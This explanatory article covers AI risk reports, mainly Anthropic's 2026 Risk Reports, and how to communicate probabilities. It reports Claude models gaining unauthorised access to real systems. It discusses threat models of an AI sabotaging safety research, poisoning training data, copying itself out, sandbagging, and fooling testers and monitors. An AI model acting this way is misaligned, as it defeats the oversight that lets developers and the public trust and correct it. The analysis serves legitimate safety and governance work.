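# Risk reports on AI systems for the people who decide

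## What is a risk report on an AI system, and who reads it?

A risk report on an AI system is a structured document in which the authors judge how much danger the system, or the company that develops it, still poses despite the safeguards in place. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, began publishing such reports in 2025. Engineers were already writing detailed risk analyses of nuclear power plants in the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary in AI risk reports comes from those analyses.

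Most of the intended readers of a risk report run or supervise companies, write laws, or command troops, and do not build AI themselves. They have to make decisions before anyone can be certain how dangerous a system is.

### Six questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet is a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. They then extended the definition to cover uncertainty and completeness, meaning how far the analysts trust their own estimates and whether their list of scenarios leaves something out. A report for someone with a decision to make needs a little more, and the authors end up with six questions to answer:

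1. What could happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. How bad would it be?
4. What stands in the way?
5. How sure are the authors?
6. What decision follows?

In AI, an answer to the first question is usually called a threat model, which describes a path from an AI system to a particular harm. For instance, a model that writes code inside an AI company might tamper with the company's safety research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates the risk of such sabotage as "very low but not negligible" in its February *Risk Report* (2026).

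Likelihood is the chance that a scenario occurs, and it means little without a unit, such as per year, per flight or per release. Severity is the size of the harm if the scenario does occur. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which is useful but can mislead. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people has the same expected loss as one certain death every year, but few ministers would treat the two alike. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, makes the general point that expected loss is not enough for decision-makers who care most about the extremes.

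The next throw of a fair die is uncertain even though the odds are known, which is called aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the odds themselves are unknown, and the uncertainty is epistemic. Risk reports on AI deal mostly with epistemic uncertainty, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to count. They have to rely on what Paté-Cornell calls Bayesian probability, a degree of belief based on all the available evidence, including expert judgement. Two reports can therefore reach the same grade from very different evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that when Anthropic assessed an unreleased system, "Model 2", in August 2026, it said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

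The sixth question differs in kind from the other five. Paté-Cornell argues that a risk analysis should not depend on the decision-maker's preferences, which should matter only afterwards, when someone weighs the risk against the benefits. Two boards can read the same estimate correctly and still decide differently. In developers' reports, the same company does both steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk, requires the same report to estimate the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them. The people who estimate the risks therefore work for the company that gains from the release, so a careful reader will assess the estimate separately from the weighing.

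### Documents that resemble a risk report

A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, describing that model's abilities, tests and behaviour. A safety framework sets out the developer's rules for which future capabilities would call for which safeguards, and who decides. At least twelve frontier developers, including Anthropic, have published a safety framework.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and it fails if the argument falls short of that standard. A risk report can conclude that the risk is high and still be a good report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the term "risk report" for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* for this reason. They were describing the level of risk as they saw it, and did not want to imply that they had met a level fixed in advance. The distinction has since become less clear. Anthropic's *Risk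 Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on misalignment (AI systems acting on goals that their developers did not intend) that closely resembles a safety case. It rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that the list of threats is sufficient.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. In a letter dated 10 August 2026, members of the US Congress questioned Anthropic about three cases in which its models had hacked companies without its knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Rep. Casar's office asked in a follow-up letter for a full report with a complete timeline, and noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Such facts should inform the next risk report, as they did when Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in raising its estimate of misalignment risk that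 August.

A risk register is a simpler document, a running internal list that gives each known risk's grade, the person responsible and the next step. Like a collection of test results, it has no overall verdict. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from a security startup, holds test results for 78 model releases. It reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. That figure is useful evidence for a risk report, but it doesn't show what a cheating model would have access to, who would notice, or what harm would follow.

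### The readers and their decisions

The chief executive of a frontier developer decides whether to train the next model and whether to release the current one. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares these decisions with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Together they decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to approve any plans that depend on it.

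A company's rules determine whether its board approves a decision or can only object to it. Anthropic's directors, and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who appoint directors, normally receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, so the board would have to object after the decision was made. Their explicit approval is required only when marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other developers' systems already pose, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

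A regulator decides whether to intervene, by demanding information, ordering a change or, where the law allows, stopping a release. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish risk frameworks (Anthropic, 2026). Absolute risk, the risk that remains after safeguards whatever other developers do, matters more to a regulator than marginal risk. A company that can't control its rivals may reasonably cite marginal risk and argue that pausing would change little if they carried on, but a regulator with authority over all of them can't accept that argument from each one.

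Ministers choose between legislating and preparing, for example by strengthening hospitals or cyber defences, and they usually need a picture of the whole industry. The International AI Safety Report 2026 provides one. The British government commissioned the report, and more than 100 experts from over 30 countries produced it, according to AI Governance Tracker's entry *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The experts excluded policy recommendations, so ministers have to answer the sixth question themselves.

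Developers' reports are least useful to a military commander, who has to decide whether to field a system with a particular crew against a particular adversary. The four threat models in Anthropic's February report are sabotage, automated research and two classes of chemical and biological weapons, and none of them concerns how a system performs in combat. The report does briefly assess Claude Gov, a version for government customers, and it considers sabotage of decisions within major governments.

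### What a standard form can fix

A common format is appealing because the readers vary so much. Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, proposed one with nine fixed categories of risk, including misuse and privacy. A summary table shows which risks apply to a product and whether the developer has done anything about each. The profile then covers test results and compliance with eight laws and standards. They filled in the template for five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, using only public information. Contents are the easiest part of a report to standardise, because readers notice an empty cell in a table more easily than an omission from a long essay.

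Choosing a scale is harder. Sherman and Eisenberg found that counting ticks gives a remote risk the same weight as an everyday one, while numerical scores, without data on actual harm, mostly reflect the weights the scorer chose. They settled for ticks, but even a tick for "mitigated" needs a baseline, and they used a model trained only for performance. Adjectives are also imprecise. When Anthropic moved its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers could tell that the estimate had risen, but not whether it had doubled or grown tenfold. The category had also shifted, with its title changing from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities for AI models" in February to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August.

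A standard can do much to keep risk reports up to date. Bowman and colleagues published their pilot report in late October 2025, but it described the risks of that summer. It dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, with only limited discussion of later models. Anthropic's policy now calls for a report every three to six months. It also calls for a coverage date, the day up to which the report describes the facts, that is no more than 30 days before publication. The August report came out on the 14th with a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest the rule allowed. Even so, the report did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after 15 July.

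Which models a report covers also matters. Companies publish system cards when they release models, but Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, although its staff use it heavily for coding and generating data. A reporting duty that begins at release would miss it. Anthropic's policy closes much of this gap by including an internal model in its risk reports when the company itself judges that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports.

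The last item is the required evidence, where rigid rules would probably become outdated fastest. The policy requires Anthropic to document capability and alignment tests for each model covered, but doesn't specify which tests. A standard that had named the tests in 2025 might now require results that no longer distinguish one model from the next. A standard could more safely require reports to state who ran each test, on which version of the model, and with what access.

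*Standardized Reporting*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists a uniform format among the benefits of such reporting, and expense and information overload among the drawbacks. Anthropic's February report, for example, runs past 100 pages, so a minister will read the summary instead.

### Failures that spread and crises that worsen

Readers of a risk report need to anticipate spreading failure, in which a fault passes from one component, agent or organisation to others and grows. A list that grades risks one at a time can hide this. Suppose a company uses a model that often misses a certain security flaw to write training data for its successor. The successor learns to miss it too, and the flaw then turns up in the software of every customer who uses the new model. Anthropic's February report covers a deliberate version of this risk, in which a model poisons the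 training data of future models.

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*. If two checks each miss a flaw one time in ten, both miss it one time in a hundred if they are independent, but nearly one time in ten if the second is a copy of the first and shares its blind spot. Paté-Cornell's main criticism of purely verbal risk assessments is that they generally leave out such dependencies.

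The other is escalation, the worsening of a conflict or crisis between states. For example, an AI system that reads satellite images might wrongly flag a neighbour's military exercise as preparation for an attack. The commander puts forces on alert as a precaution. The neighbour detects the alert, mistakes it for preparation for an attack, and mobilises. Each side's response was defensible given what it believed. Testing the image reader alone would not have revealed the danger, because much of it depended on what the other side would see and do.

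### From model cards to company-wide reports

Risk reports developed from documents written for engineers. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe a model's intended uses, technical details and ethical considerations. Sherman and Eisenberg objected that model cards lacked a standard treatment of risk and suited general-purpose systems poorly, because the worrying uses of those systems are the unintended ones. By 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing long technical reports with their models, and it became customary to publish a system card at launch. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted the first version of its scaling policy.

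Anthropic later described its Safeguards Report of May 2025 as a "proto-Risk Report". A pilot risk report followed on 28 October 2025. It covered one kind of risk, harmful autonomous action by misaligned models, and came with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026), the company's log of policy changes, says it did so because it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and because the assessments involved were more subjective than it would have liked.

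Two weeks later, on 24 February, the third version of the policy required regular risk reports, and the first company-wide report came out with it. METR (2026) then published a Frontier Risk Report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Anthropic's second company-wide report appeared in August. On 20 October, METR published an outside assessment of one chapter of that report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report.

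## What does a full report contain?

Anthropic's two company-wide Risk Reports, from February and August 2026, are the fullest reports of this kind so far. Anthropic sets their contents itself, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The February report followed an earlier version of the policy. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, a week before the August report's coverage date.

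### The prescribed contents

Under the policy, a full report starts with the facts. Anthropic has to explain how it chose its threat models and describe each one. For every AI model the report covers, it then has to present test results, any other evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place on the coverage date, with some discussion of how well they work.

Next, Anthropic has to analyse the absolute risk from each threat and discuss whether its models have crossed the corresponding capability threshold. It then gives an overall assessment, explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and outlines its plans for monitoring and reducing them.

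The report also has to cover what has happened since the previous one. Anthropic has to discuss noteworthy cases where a safeguard changed or lapsed, even temporarily, and what they mean for the level of risk. It has to review whether its decisions between reports to start using covered models internally still look reasonable. It also has to list the goals it missed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its safeguards. A board member with only half an hour might do well to start with these pages, because they show how reliable the last report was.

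If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole poses a high absolute risk and defends going ahead partly on grounds of marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic may remove passages from the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or avoid helping attackers. It has to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. In the February report, it removed one whole appendix, including its title. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

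Every report has to cover at least four threats. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model might help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons, or it might replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where an organisation relies heavily on a model and the model commits sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is automated research, which could speed up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power or brings on the other threats very quickly.

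The threshold for automated research is the most precise of the four. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling is a stricter test than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one year would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Making every researcher twice as productive might fall well short of doubling the speed of progress.

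### Dates, and updates between reports

The reports come every three to six months and cover all the models Anthropic has released by the coverage date. They also cover the riskier internal models, which must include any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The 30-day limit on the coverage date is a big improvement on the pilot report, in which Anthropic (2025) relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August, ten weeks before publication. But Anthropic introduced the coverage date partly so that its writers would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, the blogger thezvi remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

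Off-cycle updates are meant to cover the time between reports. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it has to publish an analysis of that model. It also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed in public.

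Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, is an example of such an analysis. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected customers, and rates the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also acknowledges errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at this level of capability, but said that the same rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

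Most releases do not require an update. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic has considerable discretion over what counts as "significantly". Because an analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis, a series of small advances might never trigger an update, and readers would have to wait for the next full report.

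### The February case on sabotage

The chapter on sabotage takes up about 45 of the roughly 100 pages in the February report. Anthropic argues there that the risk is "very low but not negligible", almost the same verdict Bowman and colleagues reached in the pilot. The chapter focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then Anthropic's most capable model and the one its staff used most. The chapter's claims match those in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model.

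Anthropic had in mind sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for instance from 2% to 3%. It would consider such sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did. It would consider it highly plausible if models routinely worked like senior engineers with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 was somewhere in between, since it was highly capable, but not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours.

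The argument begins with prior expectations. Earlier Claude models had shown no sign of pursuing dangerous goals, and Anthropic saw little in its training that would encourage them. Its researchers had trained misaligned models on purpose, but found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce misalignment that was subtle or coherent, meaning that the model pursues an unwanted goal consistently across many situations. This reasoning depends on new models being similar to earlier ones, so a large jump in ability or a new way of training would weaken it. Such a jump came within two months, and in April Anthropic gave the argument less weight because Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors.

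The next claim rests on the alignment assessment, a set of behavioral tests run on a model before release. Anthropic found no dangerous coherent goals in Opus 4.6, but it found some misalignment in particular contexts. The obvious worry is that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it (Goodhart's law). If material resembling the tests gets into training, a model may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. Anthropic concluded that this had not happened to a significant degree. Clear evidence of such contamination would overturn the claim, as would a model that passed the tests and then pursued a goal of its own in real use.

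Test results are weak evidence if the model can fake them, so Anthropic also had to argue that Opus 4.6 could not undermine its own assessment. The company examined whether the model could tell tests from real use, whether it could hide messages in ordinary text, and whether its written reasoning reflected what it was doing. Anthropic experimented with deliberately misaligned models and looked for warning signs in the internal workings of Opus 4.6. The claim would fail if the model recognised tests and behaved better in them than elsewhere.

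Anthropic then argued that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to carry out a complicated plot. The model had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, where people or software could read it, and it had trouble with long software projects. This claim was likely to become false for newer models soon, because developers are trying to remove these limits. Mythos Preview could already do many tasks that would take a specialist days. The measurements of Opus 4.6's abilities are also reliable only if the model was trying its best, so Anthropic considered whether sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) could have distorted them.

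The remaining support comes from safeguards. Anthropic used software to monitor both coding sessions and proposed code changes, and argued that a complex plan formed in one session could not easily spread to others. A long stretch of unmonitored activity would undermine this part of the case, and Anthropic later discovered something uncomfortably close to that.

Most of the report's argument depends on the claim that the model cannot fool its testers. Without it, a clean alignment assessment proves little, and the good record of earlier models is less reassuring, since they might have been hiding something too. A model that can deceive testers could probably also deceive monitors.

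Some invented numbers show how much this matters. For sabotage to do harm, a model has to attempt it and the attempt has to succeed. Suppose that tests and monitoring both work, that the chance of an attempt is 1 in 100, and that 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. The overall risk is then 1 in 10,000. Now allow a 2% chance that the model can fool both the testers and the monitors. In that case the analysts know much less, and might put the chance of an attempt at 1 in 10 and the chance of success at 1 in 2, which makes 1 in 20 overall. The total is

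0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 900. Around nine-tenths of the risk comes from the unlikely case in which the model is a good deceiver. More tests that assume an honest model would do almost nothing to reduce it.

Finally, Anthropic applied its claims to eight pathways to sabotage. A model might deliberately do safety research badly, either in general or on chosen projects. It might plant hidden weaknesses in code or poison training data to help future misaligned models. It might copy itself out of the company and operate on its own, or keep running inside the company without permission. Outside Anthropic, it might sabotage research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government. The April update dropped the pathways outside the company because so few customers had access to Mythos Preview.

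### What changed by August

The first of the eight claims in Anthropic's August chapter on misalignment is that models have limited covert capabilities. According to thezvi, the company acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail without it.

The new chapter divides misalignment into the kind that Anthropic already knows about and the kind that it does not. It then divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would show up across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in narrow ones. For each of the three resulting categories,

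expected harm = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

A product of several factors is small if any one of them is small enough, and Anthropic relies on different factors for known misalignment and unknown pervasive misalignment. Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic argues that it does little catastrophic harm and that safeguards would probably catch any harm it did. Unknown pervasive misalignment could be disastrous, and Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would help, so it has to argue that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

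Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment. thezvi objects that the context could be one in which the model is confident nobody is testing it. This is a good objection, because such misalignment would be the hardest to find in tests and might well appear when the stakes were highest.

According to the report, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, even though its claims implied a "very low" risk from the pathways it had analysed. Axios and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) both linked the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. The two explanations partly agree, because the incidents were among the things that had reduced Anthropic's confidence. But a reader who knows only the news accounts may think that Anthropic had found its models to be more dangerous, when it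 had mainly found that it knew less about them than it had thought.

Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted in a model, as "low". As thezvi points out, this rating alone sets a minimum of "low" for the overall risk, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a fourth case in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real system, after the three that the company disclosed in July. The incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not know about it when it wrote its February report on that model. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found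 no other case as severe.

In all four cases Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that Claude has dangerous goals, and much stronger evidence that Anthropic would not quickly notice if something went wrong. thezvi had already made this point in response to the August report, which argues that monitoring would probably detect repeated attempts at sabotage.

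Accounts of the automated research rating also conflict. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written for cybersecurity readers, says the rating stayed at "low", with noticeably less conviction. But the original summary table in the February report gives it as "very low", which makes the August rating a step up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also gives the February rating as "very low", and found it inadequately supported. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text, so later readers may have seen different wording.

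Anthropic was less confident because its best tests no longer registered gains, so it relied more on observations of its own work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic had meanwhile changed the threshold by revising its definition of automated research in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may simply continue. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but the statements that the company had not crossed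 the threshold in February and in August refer to different thresholds. thezvi expects developers to redefine a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and would like them to honour their thresholds even then.

The most serious correction concerned weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations went without this screening from May 2025 until April 2026. The screening was therefore still missing when Anthropic published its February report, which lists the classifiers among the safeguards behind a risk rating of "very low but not negligible" for known kinds of weapons. According to the cybersecurity commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic has since changed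 that rating retroactively, but to no higher than "low".

A ministry relying on the February report could not have spotted this. The report's description of the safeguard may have been accurate wherever the safeguard was running, but the ministry needed to know how much of the traffic passed through it and how Anthropic had checked.

The August report contains other admissions of this kind. thezvi lists a run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also let its grading process put pressure on models' written reasoning. This matters directly to the central claim, because if a model learns to write reasoning that graders score highly, that reasoning may stop showing what the model is really doing. thezvi was still moderately reassured by the report, having expected mistakes at least as bad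 and doubted that Anthropic would disclose them all.

The report also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, but not a leap like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The figures thezvi picks out are harder to interpret. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on one general index of ability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. One possible explanation is that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and put little effort into its other abilities. If so, a general index would understate the model's importance for the threat that Anthropic finds hardest to measure.

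The August report appears to be the latest. Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current. Under Anthropic's own timetable, the next report is due by mid-February 2027.

### What the form leaves out

Risk Reports deal only with catastrophe. Anthropic says it uses the word in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Fraud, discrimination and breaches of privacy fall well below that level, so a consumer regulator would learn very little from the two reports about the complaints it handles. Anthropic addresses lesser harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and it handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents.

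Some potentially severe risks, most conspicuously cyberattacks, have no threat model. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd to leave them out. The omission has become harder to defend since Anthropic described Mythos Preview as very capable at cybersecurity tasks and then found that its models had broken into real systems. The report discusses such incidents only as evidence about misalignment and has no chapter on how much damage criminals could do with the same skills.

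In February Anthropic said that sabotage might come about through "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The April update excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, although it still counts the unintended side effects of misaligned actions. The August chapter also excludes honest mistakes. In this respect, August's "low" covers less than February's "very low" did. This matters most to readers outside the AI industry. A hospital or an air force is probably more worried about a system that fails while trying to do its job than about one with secret aims.

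The reports also contain little about the future. The August chapter on misalignment covers present models, and considers later ones only where a misaligned present model might corrupt them. thezvi would have liked projections for future models, but accepts their omission because the document is already 186 pages long. A legislature may need two years to pass a law, and Anthropic will presumably have replaced every model in the report by then.

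A full report weighs risks against benefits, but only briefly. The February report has about four pages on the benefits of Anthropic's work as a frontier developer, then less than a page on the overall risk assessment and the decision that the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic concludes that its activities "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. It doesn't put a figure on the benefits or indicate how high the risk would have to be to change that conclusion.

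Anthropic claimed in August that its threat modelling was sufficient, essentially because it had thought hard about what could go wrong and had an answer for each of the eight pathways to sabotage. thezvi replies that good answers to eight expected dangers are little evidence of how the company would handle an unexpected one, because it prepared its defences with those eight in mind. A longer list would have the same problem. A fairer trial would use dangers that the safeguards' designers had never seen, much as a teacher sets exam questions that were not in the homework.

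## How is the size of a risk stated?

Suppose a city uses an AI system to dispatch ambulances. Its engineers think the system has about a 2% chance each year of failing badly enough that people die, though they would not be surprised by anything from 0.5% to 8%. They could report this to the mayor in four ways. They could call the risk "low". They could assign the system to a risk tier that requires a human dispatcher to stand by. They could put the risk in the "unlikely" and "major" square of a matrix, a grid that grades risks by likelihood and severity. Or they could give the mayor the 2% estimate and the range.

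Only the last option lets the mayor work out that, if nothing changes, the chance of at least one such failure in ten years is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The engineers would probably like signing that option least, because a number would make them seem more certain than they feel.

### Words

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

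The authors' disagreement about their main conclusion is more worrying, because they had worked over the text together without noticing it. The same could easily happen to a committee that agrees on the word "low" to describe the risk from an AI system.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were too fine for their evidence. They then started from the odds and settled on five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. They wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to stop people writing "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", thought the table gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on an official vocabulary. A later survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some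 Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about many other expressions.

The American agencies eventually adopted a scale. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203, gives analysts seven terms with a percentage range for each. They run from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "roughly even chance" (45–55%) to "almost certain" (95–99%).

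A scale like this helps only if readers use it. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how people read the panel's terms. The researchers showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered, and asked what probability the report's authors had meant. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the panel's table of terms and their probabilities at any time. The other two saw a percentage range next to each term, either the panel's own range or a narrower one.

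Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the panel's upper limit. A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. When the sentences included ranges, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, and the share of best estimates outside the panel's limits fell from 53% to 41%. The conversion table helped much less, even though it was one click away.

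Three of the six sentences about unlikely events contained a double negative, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent, so the grammar may have caused some of the misreading. But *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that found the same basic pattern. The study collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages, and in every sample people read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

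*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in that study clicked through to the conversion table only one time in eight. Wintle's team ran a similar experiment on the ICD 203 terms with 924 people, using sentences from real intelligence reports, and measured how far each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

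The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only words and 66% when the official range followed each term in brackets. A link to the table and a pop-up box made little difference. Even 66% is not very impressive, since the readers only had to repeat the numbers in front of them. These experiments measure whether people understood what the authors meant, not whether they would make better decisions.

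Still, the practical advice is to give numbers with the words. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* found that the literature unanimously criticised the use of words alone. The words may not even be necessary. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment that tested a NATO scale with 1,202 people, in which numerical ranges alone also conveyed the meaning significantly better than words alone.

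Numbers matter all the more because organisations define the same words differently. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026), for public bodies that build, buy or use AI, has its own scale.

| Term | US intelligence (ODNI) | UN climate panel | British government (*AI Risk Management Toolkit*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | above 66% | 50–80% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | below 33% | 5–20% |
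| Very unlikely | 5–20% | below 10% | no such term |
| Lowest term | 1–5% ("almost no chance") | below 1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | below 5% ("rare") |

American analysts use "very unlikely" for the probability that British officials call "unlikely". According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" starts at 60% for NATO and 66% for EFSA.

AI developers have not yet put numbers on their risk ratings. Anthropic's ratings, such as "very low but not negligible", come without percentages, so readers have to guess what probability is meant, much as the State Department did in 1951. Borrowing an existing scale would not help much, because none of them distinguishes between very small probabilities. The climate panel would call both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in 2 million chance "exceptionally unlikely". For a global catastrophe, the first would be alarming, but the second might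 be acceptable. A scale for AI catastrophes would need to go down in factors of ten, perhaps to one in a million per year.

Budescu wants the climate panel to redraw its bands to match everyday usage, and he has evidence that this would improve communication. Bands drawn from American answers matched the readings of British and Australian participants about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the panel's own bands. But his participants used "very unlikely" for less extreme probabilities than the panel does, so redrawing the bands to match would leave even fewer words for the small probabilities that matter in AI.

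A single word can also mix up how likely something is with how much the authors know. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Becoming less certain can still be a good reason to raise a rating, as Anthropic did in August. Suppose that analysts put a risk at 0.1%, and then come to think there is a 1 in 10 chance that they have misunderstood the system and the true figure is 5%. Their overall estimate becomes

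0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

almost six times what it was, although their best guess is still 0.1%. A reader who sees both figures knows that more research might bring the estimate back down.

### Risk tiers

Tiers link a level of capability or risk to an action, which avoids the problem of interpretation. The mayor doesn't need to know what "tier 2" means in percentages as long as everyone knows that tier 2 systems need a human dispatcher. The EU's AI law sorts AI systems into tiers of risk.

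Frontier developers, though, mostly define their tiers by capability. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that the best practice among these companies is to base decisions on capability thresholds. Under Meta's 2025 framework, reaching a threshold could stop a release or halt development. Anthropic and OpenAI used theirs more as a series of steps, with stricter safeguards at each one.

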